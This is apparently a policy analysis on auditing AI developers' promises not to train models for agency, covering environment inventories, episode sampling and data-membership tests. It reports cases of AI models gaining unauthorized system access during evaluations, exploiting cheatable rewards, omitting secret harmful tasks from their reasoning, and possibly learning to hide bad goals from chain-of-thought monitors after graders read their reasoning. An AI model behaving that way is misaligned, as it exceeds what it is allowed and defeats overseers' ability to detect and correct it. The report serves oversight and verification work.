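A stronger model, Kimi K2.7 Code, provides a counterexample. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that after RL on 1,700 coding tasks, the model improved on all six outside benchmarks, by between 4.7 and 20 percentage points. One of the six consists of software builds lasting several hours, longer than anything in the training. The model completed 5 of these tasks in 20, up from 1 before the training. The sample is small and the training was agentic throughout, but the result suggests that practice on shorter agentic tasks can help with much longer ones.

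### How little agentic training is enough

The weaker version of the argument has better support, mainly from the coding model Kimi-Dev. Yang, Wang and colleagues (*Kimi-Dev*, 2025) trained it to write each patch in a single answer within a fixed workflow, where it first names the files that need changing and then receives their contents.

The model was trained from Qwen2.5-72B-Base in three stages. The first was mid-training, which comes between pretraining and fine-tuning and uses specialised data, here about 150 billion tokens largely from GitHub. In the second, the model learned to imitate examples of DeepSeek-R1 reasoning through bugs. The third was RL on writing patches, with a reward for passing the tests. The finished model solved 48% of SWE-bench Verified with one patch per bug, and 60.4% when it wrote 40 patches per bug and chose among them using tests it had also written.

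To find out how this affected agency, Yang and colleagues saved the model before mid-training, after mid-training, after the imitation stage and after RL. They fine-tuned each version on transcripts of Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixing bugs as an agent, varying the number of transcripts from 0 to 5,016. They then tested each version as an agent that could take up to 100 turns.

After training on all 5,016 transcripts, the finished model repaired 48.6% of the bugs in one attempt each, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 49%. Its larger advantage over the original base model was that it needed less data. The base model reached its best score after about 400 million tokens of transcripts, and the finished model matched that score after about 8 million, or 100 transcripts. The base model also gained little from episodes longer than about 50 turns, while the finished model was still solving more problems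 after 70.

Someone who obtained the weights of such a model could therefore turn it into a useful agent with very little compute. One pass through 8 million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. A single high-end AI chip could do this in a few hours if memory were not a constraint.

Yang and colleagues conclude that training on single answers teaches skills, such as finding a bug and reviewing one's own work, that later serve an agent. But their experiment cannot show that training without any agentic data has this effect, because the mid-training data included artificial examples of reasoning and "agentic interaction patterns". The model saw these roughly 20 billion tokens four times, so they made up about 80 billion of the 150 billion mid-training tokens. If the examples include records of interactive episodes, then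 under the working definition Kimi-Dev was already trained for autonomous agency before its RL began.

After each of the four versions had been trained on 200 transcripts, the one saved straight after mid-training did about as well as the later ones. Much of the benefit therefore came from mid-training, which included the agentic material. Yang and colleagues did not repeat mid-training without that material, so nobody knows how much of the benefit would have remained.

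The tests with no transcripts come closest to testing the full argument, because they show how single-answer RL affects a model that must then act without further training. The version saved after RL did slightly worse than the version saved just before it. Yang and colleagues suspect that RL had tied the model too closely to the format of the fixed workflow. After training on a few hundred transcripts, the RL version usually did at least as well as the earlier one.

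Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report in *LIMI* that fine-tuning the model GLM-4.5 on just 78 examples raised its score on AgencyBench, a set of ten long software and research tasks, from 45.1% to 73.5%. Fine-tuning the same model on 10,000 examples from another collection gave only 47.8%. Each of the 78 examples was a complete record of GPT-5 and a doctoral student working together on a task. The records averaged 42,400 tokens, or about 3.3 million in total. Xiao and colleagues conclude that agency comes from a few well-chosen demonstrations and not from large amounts of data.

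It matters that GLM-4.5 had already been trained for agentic tasks before Xiao and colleagues worked on it. *GLM-4.5* (2025) reports that the developers put large numbers of synthetic agent transcripts into mid-training. They then built separate expert models for reasoning, agentic tasks and general chat, trained them further with RL, and taught the final model to imitate all three. That model solved 64.2% of SWE-bench Verified and scored 70.1% on TAU-Bench, a test of tool use. Its developers presented it as one of the best agentic models available.

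The 78 examples therefore improved a model that was already an agent. They may have mostly taught it to use SII CLI, the command-line program in which Xiao and colleagues collected the examples and ran AgencyBench. On seven other benchmarks, also run with SII CLI, the average gain works out to a little over 3 points, compared with 28 on AgencyBench. Without SII CLI, the gain on those seven was about 1 point. Before this training, GLM-4.5 had scored lower on them with SII CLI than without it, which suggests that the program was unfamiliar to the model.

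The training and test tasks may also overlap. Xiao and colleagues' example of a user request is a five-part job to build a Gomoku game with an undo button and a computer opponent. One of AgencyBench's ten tasks is also to build a Gomoku game, from the basic rules to an advanced opponent. With only ten tasks, even one that closely resembled the training data could noticeably raise the score.

LIMI still shows that a very small dataset can greatly change how well an existing agent does at particular tasks, but not that 78 examples would turn a model trained only to reason into an agent. Fine-tuning a model with no agentic history on the same examples would test that. Two of the other datasets that Xiao and colleagues tried, with 260 and 7,610 examples, made GLM-4.5 worse on AgencyBench, which suggests that success is not guaranteed.

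### The missing test at the frontier

An experiment tests the full argument only if the training was not interactive and the test required the model to act. Few of these experiments meet both conditions.

| Experiment | Was the training interactive? | Did the test require acting? |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | No, in their own training runs | No |
| Huan and colleagues | No | No |
| Amazon, before RL | Not stated | Yes, questions on web pages |
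| Amazon, after RL | Yes | Yes, questions on web pages |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Yes, exam-style questions with an interpreter |
| *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* | Not until the introductory agentic training | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | Not in RL, but probably in part of mid-training | Yes, software repair |
| Xiao and colleagues | Yes | Yes, long software and research tasks |

The experiments whose training was most clearly free of agentic data tested only question answering. Most of those that tested action included agentic data somewhere in the training or used a model whose earlier training is uncertain. The closest tests of the effect of reasoning training alone on action are Kimi-Dev without transcripts and Amazon's model before RL. Both results suggest that reasoning on its own transfers poorly to action.

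Most of the models are also small or old by the standards of 2026. Hu and colleagues ran their controlled experiment on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), which tries to reconcile the conflicting findings on transfer, tests mathematics-only RL on models with 12 and 14 billion parameters. No controlled test on a frontier model appears to have been published.

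It is hard to predict the results for larger models. They have probably learned more about acting from pretraining, so reasoning training might be enough to make them act as agents. They also tend to follow instructions better, so a prompt that explains the tools might overcome the reluctance to use them that Yu and colleagues saw. But size isn't the only factor. When Yu and colleagues trained two models with the same RL method and data, the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving while an older 7-billion-parameter model stalled. The older model started learning again once they gave it problems closer to its level.

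Developers have little reason to run the missing test, because they usually want agents and add agentic data early. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a typical sequence, in which mid-training includes long agentic data and is followed by RL for reasoning, then RL for agentic tasks. A snapshot taken after the reasoning stage would look like a reasoning model, but it would already have been trained on agent transcripts, so its performance as an agent would be weak evidence of what reasoning training does alone.

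Agentic data in mid-training can have a measurable effect even in small models. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) compares versions of a small model with and without agentic mid-training. Mid-training on 340 billion tokens of this data improved agentic performance by more than 6%, with a significant part of the gain in the first 34 billion. After the same further training, the versions with agentic mid-training also did better on tests of research, software engineering and tool use.

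On this evidence, a developer that kept agentic material out of every training stage would probably get a weaker agent than one that didn't, at least until somebody fine-tuned the model. A developer that kept it out of only the RL stage might still get a fairly good agent. The mid-training data therefore matters as much as the list of RL environments to an auditor who wants to infer anything about capability from a clean training history.

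## Inspecting training environments and training data

To check a no-agency-training commitment, an auditor has to look for interactive episodes, and transcripts of them, in every stage of training. The auditor can start with the environment inventory, comparing it with records that the developer keeps for other reasons. The auditor then identifies which environments are interactive, reads a sample of episodes, and traces data that came from earlier models. Pretraining and fine-tuning data need a separate check because the inventory lists only RL environments.

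### Published inventories

Some developers that release their models' weights already publish partial inventories. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) includes a table that counts about 85,000 agent tasks by type. The model practised 50,275 search tasks with real web search and 24,667 coding tasks built from GitHub bug reports and their fixes. Another 5,908 problems in mathematics, logic and data science came with a code interpreter. The remaining 4,417 were general tasks, such as planning a trip, in 1,827 environments that an AI agent had built.

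An auditor would need more than this table, which covers only agent tasks. DeepSeek trained the model on reasoning problems in the same RL stage, so the table doesn't show what share of the training was agentic. It also doesn't give episode lengths.

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report by the chip maker NVIDIA on one of its models, covers reasoning and agentic training together. It describes 21 environments and 37 RL datasets. The table below groups them by subject and applies the working definition to each group. Some of the answers are guesses because the descriptions are short.

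| Subject | What the model practised | Interactive? |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Competition problems, with and without a Python tool, and formal proofs | Yes with Python, probably not without |
| Code | Competition problems, and software patches written in a single step | Probably not |
| Science | Difficult scientific problems | Probably not |
| Instruction following | Complex user instructions | Only if the user's messages depend on the model's replies |
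| Safety | Avoiding needless refusals and resisting attempts to get round its rules | Probably not |
| Long context | Tasks with very long inputs | Probably not |
| Reasoning puzzles | A public collection called Reasoning Gym | Probably not |
| Tool use | Conversations with tools, and work in a computer terminal | Yes |

In a later stage, the model also fixed GitHub bugs inside a sandbox, which is clearly interactive.

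The two companies count environments differently. DeepSeek counts one set of travel data with its own tools as an environment. NVIDIA's 21 environments are much broader, and one of them could contain thousands of DeepSeek's. A regulator would have to define what counts as one environment, or a developer could make a long list look short by grouping environments together. The regulator could require a separate entry for each combination of tools, interaction loop and scoring program, since an inspector has to read the code for these anyway.

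The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the model's agentic data by the number of tools. The developers collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub, generated over 20,000 artificial ones, and gave different combinations to thousands of simulated agents. They then fine-tuned the model on transcripts of these agents at work. An inventory of RL environments would miss these transcripts, even though the working definition counts them as agentic training.

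All three companies wanted to build agents and had no reason to hide it. Their reports show that a developer can compile an inventory, but not how complete that inventory would be if the developer had promised not to train for agency.

### Checking the inventory against other records

Environments are software, so the developer's code repositories should contain them. NVIDIA routed all its RL episodes for Nemotron 3 Super through a system called NeMo Gym, which has separate components for running the agent, querying the model and computing the score. An auditor could list every environment in such a system and compare that list with the inventory. Outsiders can already do some of this for Nemotron 3 Super, because NVIDIA has published most of the environments.

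Purchase contracts are useful because the seller also has a copy. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which covers a larger model in the same family, describes work with data vendors on questions that take 50 to 100 web searches to answer. NVIDIA also used office tasks from AfterQuery. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, 2026) describes a dataset from another vendor, Surge AI, devoted to long tasks with tools. An auditor who found an invoice for such a dataset could ask where it appears in the inventory.

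A developer can build its own environments instead of buying them. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an automated system that builds a working environment, with tools and tasks, from just the name of a field, such as flight booking. An auditor would have to find the code that generates the environments and then ask how the developer used them.

Job logs show what ran on the developer's computers. For each attempt at a GitHub bug, NVIDIA's software started a sandbox containing the project's code. Kimi K2's developers built a system that could run more than 10,000 sandboxes at once. Activity on this scale should be easy to see in the logs, but it doesn't prove that the training was agentic. Kimi K2's developers also used sandboxes for competition programming, where a sandbox may do nothing but test a finished answer. The auditor has to find out whether the sandbox sent anything back to the model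 before the episode ended.

Some agentic training needs no sandbox. K2-Horizon's developers used one language model to simulate the tools and another to simulate the user. The job logs from such training would show one model repeatedly calling others, which also happens when a model grades written answers. Any check against the logs also assumes they are complete, which the developer would have to establish from its computing records.

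### Sorting the environments

After making the list as complete as possible, the auditor should classify each environment by recording the maximum number of steps, the available tools, whether the effects of an action last, and how the program computes the score.

The number of steps and the tools decide most cases under the working definition. The other two properties, lasting state and the scoring rule, help a regulator judge how serious a case is. In Kimi K2's simulated environments, changes made by one tool call persisted for the next, whereas a calculator has no lasting state. The scoring rule shows whether the developer rewarded a correct statement or a change in the environment, such as a repaired program that passes its tests.

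*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) defines a task as a problem, an environment and a verification system, and an auditor needs to see all three. In an example from *DeepSeek-V3.2*, a user wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou, with no repeated hotels or restaurants and a spending limit that depends on the price of the second night's hotel. The environment gives the model 14 functions for looking up hotels, trains, weather and so on, and a fifteenth for submitting the plan. An auditor who read only the prompt would mistake this tool-use task for a logic puzzle.

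Dataset names can also mislead. The fine-tuning data for Nemotron 3 Ultra includes 3.7 million non-proof mathematics examples, and in 1.8 million of them the model that wrote the solution called tools. A developer could honestly label this data "mathematics" even though almost half of it may count as agentic.

NVIDIA's PivotRL method is harder to classify. It takes a transcript of an expert agent and picks a turn where the next action of the model being trained is uncertain. The model proposes an action and earns a reward if the action is similar enough to the expert's. Nothing responds to the action, so each attempt has only one step. NVIDIA used this method for programming, search, terminal use and conversations with tools, because it takes much less compute than running whole episodes.

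A rule that counted only the steps in RL episodes would allow PivotRL. The working definition covers it because its training material consists of transcripts of interactive episodes. The inventory should therefore record where each environment's prompts came from, as well as what happens after the model answers.

Anthropic has shown that a developer can sort its environments in this way. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes the company's response after its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during evaluations. Among other measures, Anthropic paused "higher-risk" RL environments for several weeks on models it had not yet released, and meanwhile built a classifier to monitor these environments. By the end of August most RL had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for manual review and others for an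 updated classifier.

To pause some environments and leave others running, Anthropic must have had a list of them and a way to rank them. It probably ranked them by the danger of a model breaking out of its environment or misusing its access, which would not separate interactive environments from the rest. OpenAI also sorts its training work by risk, and said it reserved its strictest security rules for work that involved its Astra models or cyber tasks. Neither classification matches the working definition. But checking whether the model receives a reply before the episode ends is easier than judging how dangerous an environment is, so a developer that can sort environments by danger can presumably sort them this way too.

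Anthropic's experience also shows how quickly an inventory can go out of date. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month, and in that time flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks and rewards a model could earn by cheating. It then required every repaired environment to pass a new review before re-entering training. An auditor could ask a developer to label environments for interactivity during a review like this.

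### Reading a sample of episodes

Inspectors can read an environment's code to see what it allows and its episodes to see what happened in it, but there are too many episodes for anyone to read them all. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the total for Nemotron 3 Super at 1.2 million. Since NVIDIA collected 4,096 episodes for each weight update in the main RL stage, that total would cover only about 300 updates.

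Suppose that a share p of the logged episodes is agentic. A randomly chosen episode is not agentic with probability 1 − p, so a random sample of n episodes misses all the agentic ones with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this has to be 0.05 or less, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

which is close to 3/p when p is small. The required sample grows quickly as agentic episodes become rarer.

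| Agentic share of the log | Sample needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 78 in 1 million | About 38,000 |
| 78 in 7 million | About 269,000 |

The number 78 is the size of the LIMI dataset, a set of fine-tuning examples that greatly improved an existing agent on some tasks. The formula applies to fine-tuning examples as well as RL episodes. NVIDIA fine-tuned Nemotron 3 Super on more than 7 million samples, so the last row is more realistic for a developer of that size.

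If an auditor reads 300 random episodes and finds nothing agentic, that supports the claim that less than 1% of the log is agentic. But a log of a million episodes could still contain almost 10,000 agentic ones, and Kimi-Dev needed only 100 agent transcripts to become a useful agent.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, apply the same mathematics to inspecting AI chips. If inspectors test one chip in a thousand and an attacker has tampered with 1,000 chips, the inspectors have a 63% chance of testing at least one of them. If the attacker has tampered with only 78, the chance is about 7.5%. Sampling therefore works well against large-scale cheating but poorly when the cheating involves only a few well-chosen items.

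The calculation assumes that the sample is random, that the log is complete, and that the human or automated reviewer recognises every agentic episode in the sample. The auditor can satisfy the first assumption by choosing the sample only after the developer has fixed the contents of the log. Even a very large sample cannot reveal episodes that the developer never logged.

The third assumption is also unlikely to hold exactly. If the classifier recognises only 80% of agentic episodes and its mistakes are random, the first figure in the table rises from 299 to 373. Always missing the same kind of episode would be worse. *DeepSeek-V3.2* mentions that some agent programs, including Terminus, return the results of tool calls as if they were messages from the user. A classifier that looked for the usual tool markers could mistake these transcripts for ordinary chat, which the working definition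 exempts. This is a practical problem, since NVIDIA used a version of Terminus to generate all 84,864 terminal transcripts for Nemotron 3 Super.

False alarms also make agentic episodes harder to find. If 78 in every million episodes in a log were agentic, a sample of 38,000 would contain about three. If the classifier flagged those three along with 1% of the other episodes, a reviewer would have to find them among roughly 380 false alarms. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed flawed environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

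If the log records the environment for each episode, an auditor can do better by sampling from every environment than by sampling the whole log at random. Reading 20 episodes from each of 21 environments means reading only 420 episodes, and would reveal any environment in which every episode was interactive, however small its share of training. A random sample of the whole log is then mainly useful for finding episodes that don't match their labels. The auditor still has to read each environment's code, because a model may rarely use a tool that the environment offers, and the sampled episodes may not show it.

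Software can do much of the reading. DeepSeek already uses AI agents to inspect new environments, along with other agents' attempts at them, for factual errors and ways to cheat. A similar program could read every logged episode, which would remove the need for sampling, though it would still misclassify some.

### Data from other models

Developers now train models on large amounts of text written by other models. *Nemotron 3 Super* lists 279,116 simulated customer-service conversations and 1.5 million tool-use transcripts. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 generated some of the transcripts. For its programming data, NVIDIA recorded Qwen3-Coder and MiniMax M2.5 running in several command-line programs.

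The auditor doesn't need to know how these other models were trained, because the transcripts are in NVIDIA's own files. But if a developer starts from another company's weights, the auditor would need an inventory for every ancestor of the model, back to the first random weights, because the working definition also covers ancestors.

Even within one company, the final model's inventory can leave out important training. DeepSeek-V3.2's developers first trained separate specialist models, including ones for agentic coding, agentic search and general agentic tasks, then used them to write training data for the final model. A developer could accurately list the final model's RL environments but omit those used to train the agentic specialists.

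Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialist teachers in another way. It made its own attempts at tasks, and a teacher scored each token. The signal for a token was roughly

log(probability the teacher gives the token) − log(probability the student gives it)

so the student became more likely to write what the teacher would have written. NVIDIA did this twice, training new teachers from the improved student before the second round.

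Some of these attempts were interactive, so they count as agentic training. But a developer could use an agent to teach a student that only answers mathematics questions. None of the student's episodes would be interactive, and the teacher wouldn't be an ancestor, because the student doesn't start from the teacher's weights. The working definition would allow this, just as it allows imitation of an agent's final answers, but the auditor should at least record which teachers the developer used and how it trained them.

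### Agent transcripts in pretraining text

The working definition exempts agent transcripts that were collected in a general web scrape, so an auditor can't simply count the transcripts in the pretraining text. The number of transcripts online is probably growing, partly because researchers publish them as datasets. *TOUCAN* (2025), for instance, offers 1.5 million examples of agents using real tools. No one appears to have published a measurement of how much agentic text a typical web scrape now contains.

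A developer can also add such data on purpose before fine-tuning. *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes an "agentic mid-training" stage for a model meant for long research tasks. In a case like this, the list of data sources and their weights should show that the exemption doesn't apply.

The auditor could also search the text for markers and phrases that common agent programs produce, and compare how often they appear there and in a public web scrape from the same months. A much higher frequency in the training text would suggest that the developer had added agent transcripts or kept them while filtering out other pages. The test would be rough, because a developer who favoured programming pages for innocent reasons would also raise the frequency.

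### Testing the model for traces of its training data

If the auditor doubts the records, they may be able to get some evidence of the training data from the model. Most tests for this rely on memorization, which makes a model more likely to reproduce text it was trained to predict. In a membership inference test, the auditor checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to a given text than to similar texts it was not trained on. Another approach is to plant a random string, called a canary, in data that the developer might use, and later check whether the model assigns it an unusually high probability.

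These tests work less well after RL because there is no fixed text to memorize. The model learns from its own attempts and may never see the reference solution that an auditor would use for the test. In *From Representation to Readout* (2026), researchers trained Qwen2-7B with RL on part of a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy rose to 17.0% on the problems used in training and fell to 8.8% on the others. The training had clearly affected the model's behaviour, but tests based on probabilities barely distinguished the two groups of problems.

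Researchers have therefore looked for other traces. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) finds that in RL, how a model behaves on a prompt is a better sign that the prompt was used in training than how closely the model fits a fixed answer. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) looks for similar structure in the model's reasoning, and *LaRA* (2026) examines the model's internal representations layer by layer. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) provides a benchmark for comparing such methods, built partly by mixing half the problems from mathematics competitions into a larger RL dataset.

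These methods could help an auditor who already suspects that a developer used a particular set of tasks, such as a public collection of GitHub bugs. They can't reveal an environment that the auditor has never seen, because the auditor needs its prompts to run the test. The experiments have used mostly mathematics problems, so it is unclear how well the methods would work on long agentic episodes.

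*Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) proposes a way to check whether an AI company has broken a promise not to use customers' documents in RL. The auditor tries to plant a habit, rather than a string, in the model. To do this, the auditor uploads documents that contain a rare marker and asks questions about them. When an answer contains an odd feature, such as a particular row of emoji, the auditor tends to rate it highly, but only if the document has the marker. If the company trains on the documents together with the ratings, the model should learn a faint association between the marker and the emoji.

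To test for this, the auditor takes new documents, with and without the marker, and measures

s = average of [ log p(emoji | document with marker) − log p(emoji | document without marker) ]

where p is the probability that the model gives to the emoji at the same point in its answer. A value of s well above zero suggests that the company used the documents.

Chen and colleagues tested this on two datasets, training 50 small models with the documents and 50 without for each. The marked examples made up 1% of the training data. On the first dataset, the test detected 67% of the models trained on the documents and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. On the second, it detected 60%. An ordinary canary made of random text did little better than chance. The effect on each model was small. On the first dataset, s averaged about 0.08, meaning the marker made the emoji about 8% more likely. When the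 marked examples fell below 0.1% of the data, the signal disappeared.

A test with these error rates could justify further questions, but not an accusation. If half of developers had broken the promise, about 87% of those who failed the test would have broken it. If only one in ten had, the figure would fall to about 43%.

The method would also need changing to help verify a no-agency-training commitment, because it detects the use of documents, not agentic training. An auditor might plant marked agent transcripts where a developer is likely to collect training data, such as in public datasets or the logs of the developer's own coding product. A positive result would be evidence that the developer had trained on those transcripts. Nobody seems to have tried this. The auditor would have to plant the transcripts before training began, and a developer that built its own environments might never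 collect them.

### Missing records and ambiguous environments

A large omission is hard to get past an auditor who compares several kinds of records. To hide an RL environment that ran for weeks, a developer would have to remove it from the code repositories, the job logs and perhaps a vendor's accounts, and rely on everyone involved to keep quiet. A brief fine-tuning run on a hundred transcripts leaves far fewer traces. If the developer withholds the records of that run, the auditor has nothing to sample, and tests of whether the model was trained on particular text help only if the auditor can guess which transcripts were used.

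Even complete records would not settle the purpose of some environments, such as those in which a model writes a software patch in a single step. NVIDIA's report on Nemotron 3 Super describes this training as preparation for fixing bugs as an agent, but the code and episodes alone would not have revealed that purpose.

An environment with no obvious link to agency can make a model a better agent. Mehta and Chen trained separate copies of Nemotron 3.5 Super on five kinds of task. The copy trained on business documents, without the kind of software tools that AutomationBench tests, gained 8.0 percentage points on that benchmark. The largest gain they highlight there is 12.7 points. Their company sells such tasks, which gives it an interest in the result. The model was also probably a capable agent already, so the result may not hold for a model trained only to reason. But it suggests that an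 auditor could classify every environment correctly and still misjudge which ones had made the model more agentic.

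## When developers were wrong about their own training

Developers can be wrong about what their own training contained, so a gap in an environment inventory may be a mistake rather than concealment. The closest precedent for checking a commitment not to train for agency is another promise to leave something out of training. Anthropic and OpenAI both meant to stop graders (the programs or models that score attempts) from reading a model's chain of thought during RL, and both later found that some graders had read it.

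The policy protects the chain of thought so that overseers can use it to spot a model planning to misbehave. If a grader penalizes the model for writing such plans, the model may learn to stop writing them but still misbehave. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI giving this reason for advising against strong optimization pressure on chains of thought.

### Anthropic's errors

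In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a document describing the model and its safety tests, Anthropic stated flatly that it had not rewarded or penalized the content of the model's reasoning during reinforcement learning. No later disclosure appears to contradict this, but readers had only the company's word for it.

The statement about the next model, Opus 4.6, had an exception. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in February, disclosed that a technical error had let the reward signal take account of reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. Most of these came late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse.

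Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected customers, disclosed a much larger error. In about 8% of that model's RL episodes, the code that computed the reward had access to the chain of thought. The affected environments covered computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic gave no percentage for either.

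The February statement about Opus 4.6 was therefore correct but incomplete. It described one error and gave a figure for it, but did not mention a second. Because the admission was so exact, a reader could easily have assumed that Anthropic had checked everything.

Opus 4 had a similar problem for a different reason. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, attributes it to unclear priorities at Anthropic about whether to avoid training against the chain of thought (CoT) at all. A company can break a promise because the staff who build its environments don't know it applies to them.

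Anthropic doesn't know whether the 8% error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. Even when a grader has access to the reasoning, it may not affect the score. For example, it wouldn't affect a script that only checks the contents of a spreadsheet. But in some cases the graders included preference models, which are trained to predict which responses people would prefer, and the reasoning could have affected their scores.

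The error also makes the results of earlier tests harder to interpret. In one test, Anthropic told models to carry out a secret harmful task alongside an ordinary one. Opus 4.5 mentioned the secret task in its reasoning 74% of the time and Opus 4.6 only 26%. In February, Anthropic suggested that training on reasoning written by earlier models might help explain why its newer models didn't reliably mention such tasks. The larger error is another possible explanation for Opus 4.6's result, but readers of the system card could not have considered it.

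### How easy the errors were to find

Redwood Research guesses that many groups at Anthropic were building environments in parallel, that any of them could have made the mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. It thinks that reading 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received would probably have revealed the 8% error, if the reader had been told to look for it. It estimates that noticing the problem in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours of work, and that setting up a fairly reliable check on new environments should have taken a couple of weeks.

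The sampling formula used for agentic episodes supports this. The table also includes the error OpenAI found in GPT-5.4 Thinking. The last column shows how many episodes each percentage would represent in a run of 1.2 million, the published estimate for Nemotron 3 Super.

| Error | Share of episodes | Chance that 100 random episodes include at least one | Affected episodes in a run of 1.2 million |
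|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% | 96,000 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 18,000 |
| Opus 4.6, smaller error | Under 0.01% | Under 1% | Under 120 |

Random sampling would almost certainly have missed the smallest error. Redwood Research suggests examining more closely the parts of training that influence the model most, such as the end, where that error was concentrated. An auditor looking for agentic training could do the same, since even about a hundred transcripts can affect a model, as they did with Kimi-Dev.

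### OpenAI's search of past runs

When Redwood Research criticized Anthropic, it praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' chains of thought free of such pressure. Redwood had heard that OpenAI staff were putting a lot of effort into this. OpenAI later reported that it had made the same mistake as Anthropic.

OpenAI built a system that automatically detects when graders can read the chain of thought, and used it to scan earlier training runs. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the scan showed that language-model graders had seen the chain of thought in part of the RL for recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader graded 1.5% of episodes.

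The search was possible only because OpenAI still had the relevant records, which presumably included either what the graders received or the code that assembled it. The staff's intentions, their confidence in their work, and the good opinion of well-connected outsiders had not been enough to find the problem.

### Redwood Research's review

OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft of its report before publishing it. OpenAI had concluded that the mistake probably did not make its models' reasoning much less useful to overseers, and Redwood Research mostly agreed after weighing two lines of evidence.

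One comparison was between graders that could see the chain of thought and graders that could not. Their scores agreed about as often as the scores of two graders that both could not see it but had slightly different instructions. Any effect of seeing the reasoning was therefore too small to distinguish from the effect of rewording the grader's prompt.

The other was a monitorability score, which measures how useful a chain of thought is for monitoring the model. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score was unaffected, but it did not repeat that of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

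Redwood Research called this moderately strong evidence because a large effect had been plausible beforehand and would have shown up in these measurements. The evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern Redwood would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models.

A small effect on the grader could still matter over a very long training run. Suppose the model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowers the score only in those. The model could learn to omit that goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, and the monitorability score might not change. Redwood Research thinks such a model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage, but evidence that the model had bad goals in the first place would be lost. Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the mistake had taught the models to leave out such evidence.

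In this example the grader would penalize 0.1% of 1.5% of all episodes, or 15 in a million. (Redwood Research gives 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high.) If the run contained ten trillion tokens, as Redwood Research guesses, the penalized episodes would still contain 150 million tokens. Redwood Research estimates up to 1.5 billion, assuming that seeing the reasoning changed the score in 1% of affected episodes. Two graders with differently worded prompts might disagree 3% of the time, so OpenAI's comparison could not rule out a change of 1%.

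Knowing how much RL the run used would have made these estimates much more useful, but OpenAI withheld the figure as commercially sensitive. Redwood Research considers this the most important fact missing from OpenAI's report. OpenAI staff also said they thought the example about power-seeking goals was unlikely, but could not share their reasons.

OpenAI published a comparison that partly makes up for the missing number. It deliberately ran experiments with graders that put pressure on the chain of thought, and various amounts of RL did not change the properties it measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of the experiments used more affected samples than any of the released models had. Redwood Research found this compelling for the properties OpenAI tested, but pointed out that a rare habit, such as occasionally mentioning a bad goal, might respond to training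 at a different speed.

The draft had left out other information that Redwood Research needed to judge OpenAI's main claims. When Redwood asked, OpenAI added answers to all of Redwood's most important questions. This made the published report more informative, but in places OpenAI still said that something was fine based on evidence it did not share.

How convincing the report is depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. Redwood Research found it very reasonable if readers assume that the missing facts support OpenAI, somewhat weaker if they ignore claims made without evidence, and "absolutely not convincing" if they assume that OpenAI would select facts to reassure them. An auditor checking a commercially costly promise would have to take this last possibility seriously.

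### Consequences for a no-agency-training commitment

Both companies disclosed these errors themselves, and nothing suggests that they had lied before. Redwood Research also notes that Anthropic's safety case relied little on chains of thought, and that Anthropic probably took more care with the parts that mattered more to the case. A developer might also take more care over a public promise about agency. Even so, a regulator should expect some sincere declarations to be false and require developers to search their records before signing a declaration.

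Developers would also have to keep those records. OpenAI found its error with a tool that didn't exist when it trained at least some of the affected models, so an inventory that passes an audit today might fail one next year. The commitment could require the developer to keep its training episodes, the code for its environments and the exact inputs to its graders for as long as the model is in use.

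A regulator would need a policy for small, honest breaches too. The working definition has no minimum, so agentic training in 1.5% of episodes would break the promise. The developer could go back to a version of the model saved before the breach and redo the training from there, but this may be very expensive for a large model. If reporting an error carried as heavy a penalty as hiding one, developers would have little reason to build tools like OpenAI's.

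Errors can also pass from one model to the next. Anthropic starts training its models partly on transcripts from earlier ones, and it traces this chain back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A declaration that covered only the newest model's RL would miss this influence. An agentic environment included in training by accident could affect later models in the same way if the developer used the resulting agent to write their training data.

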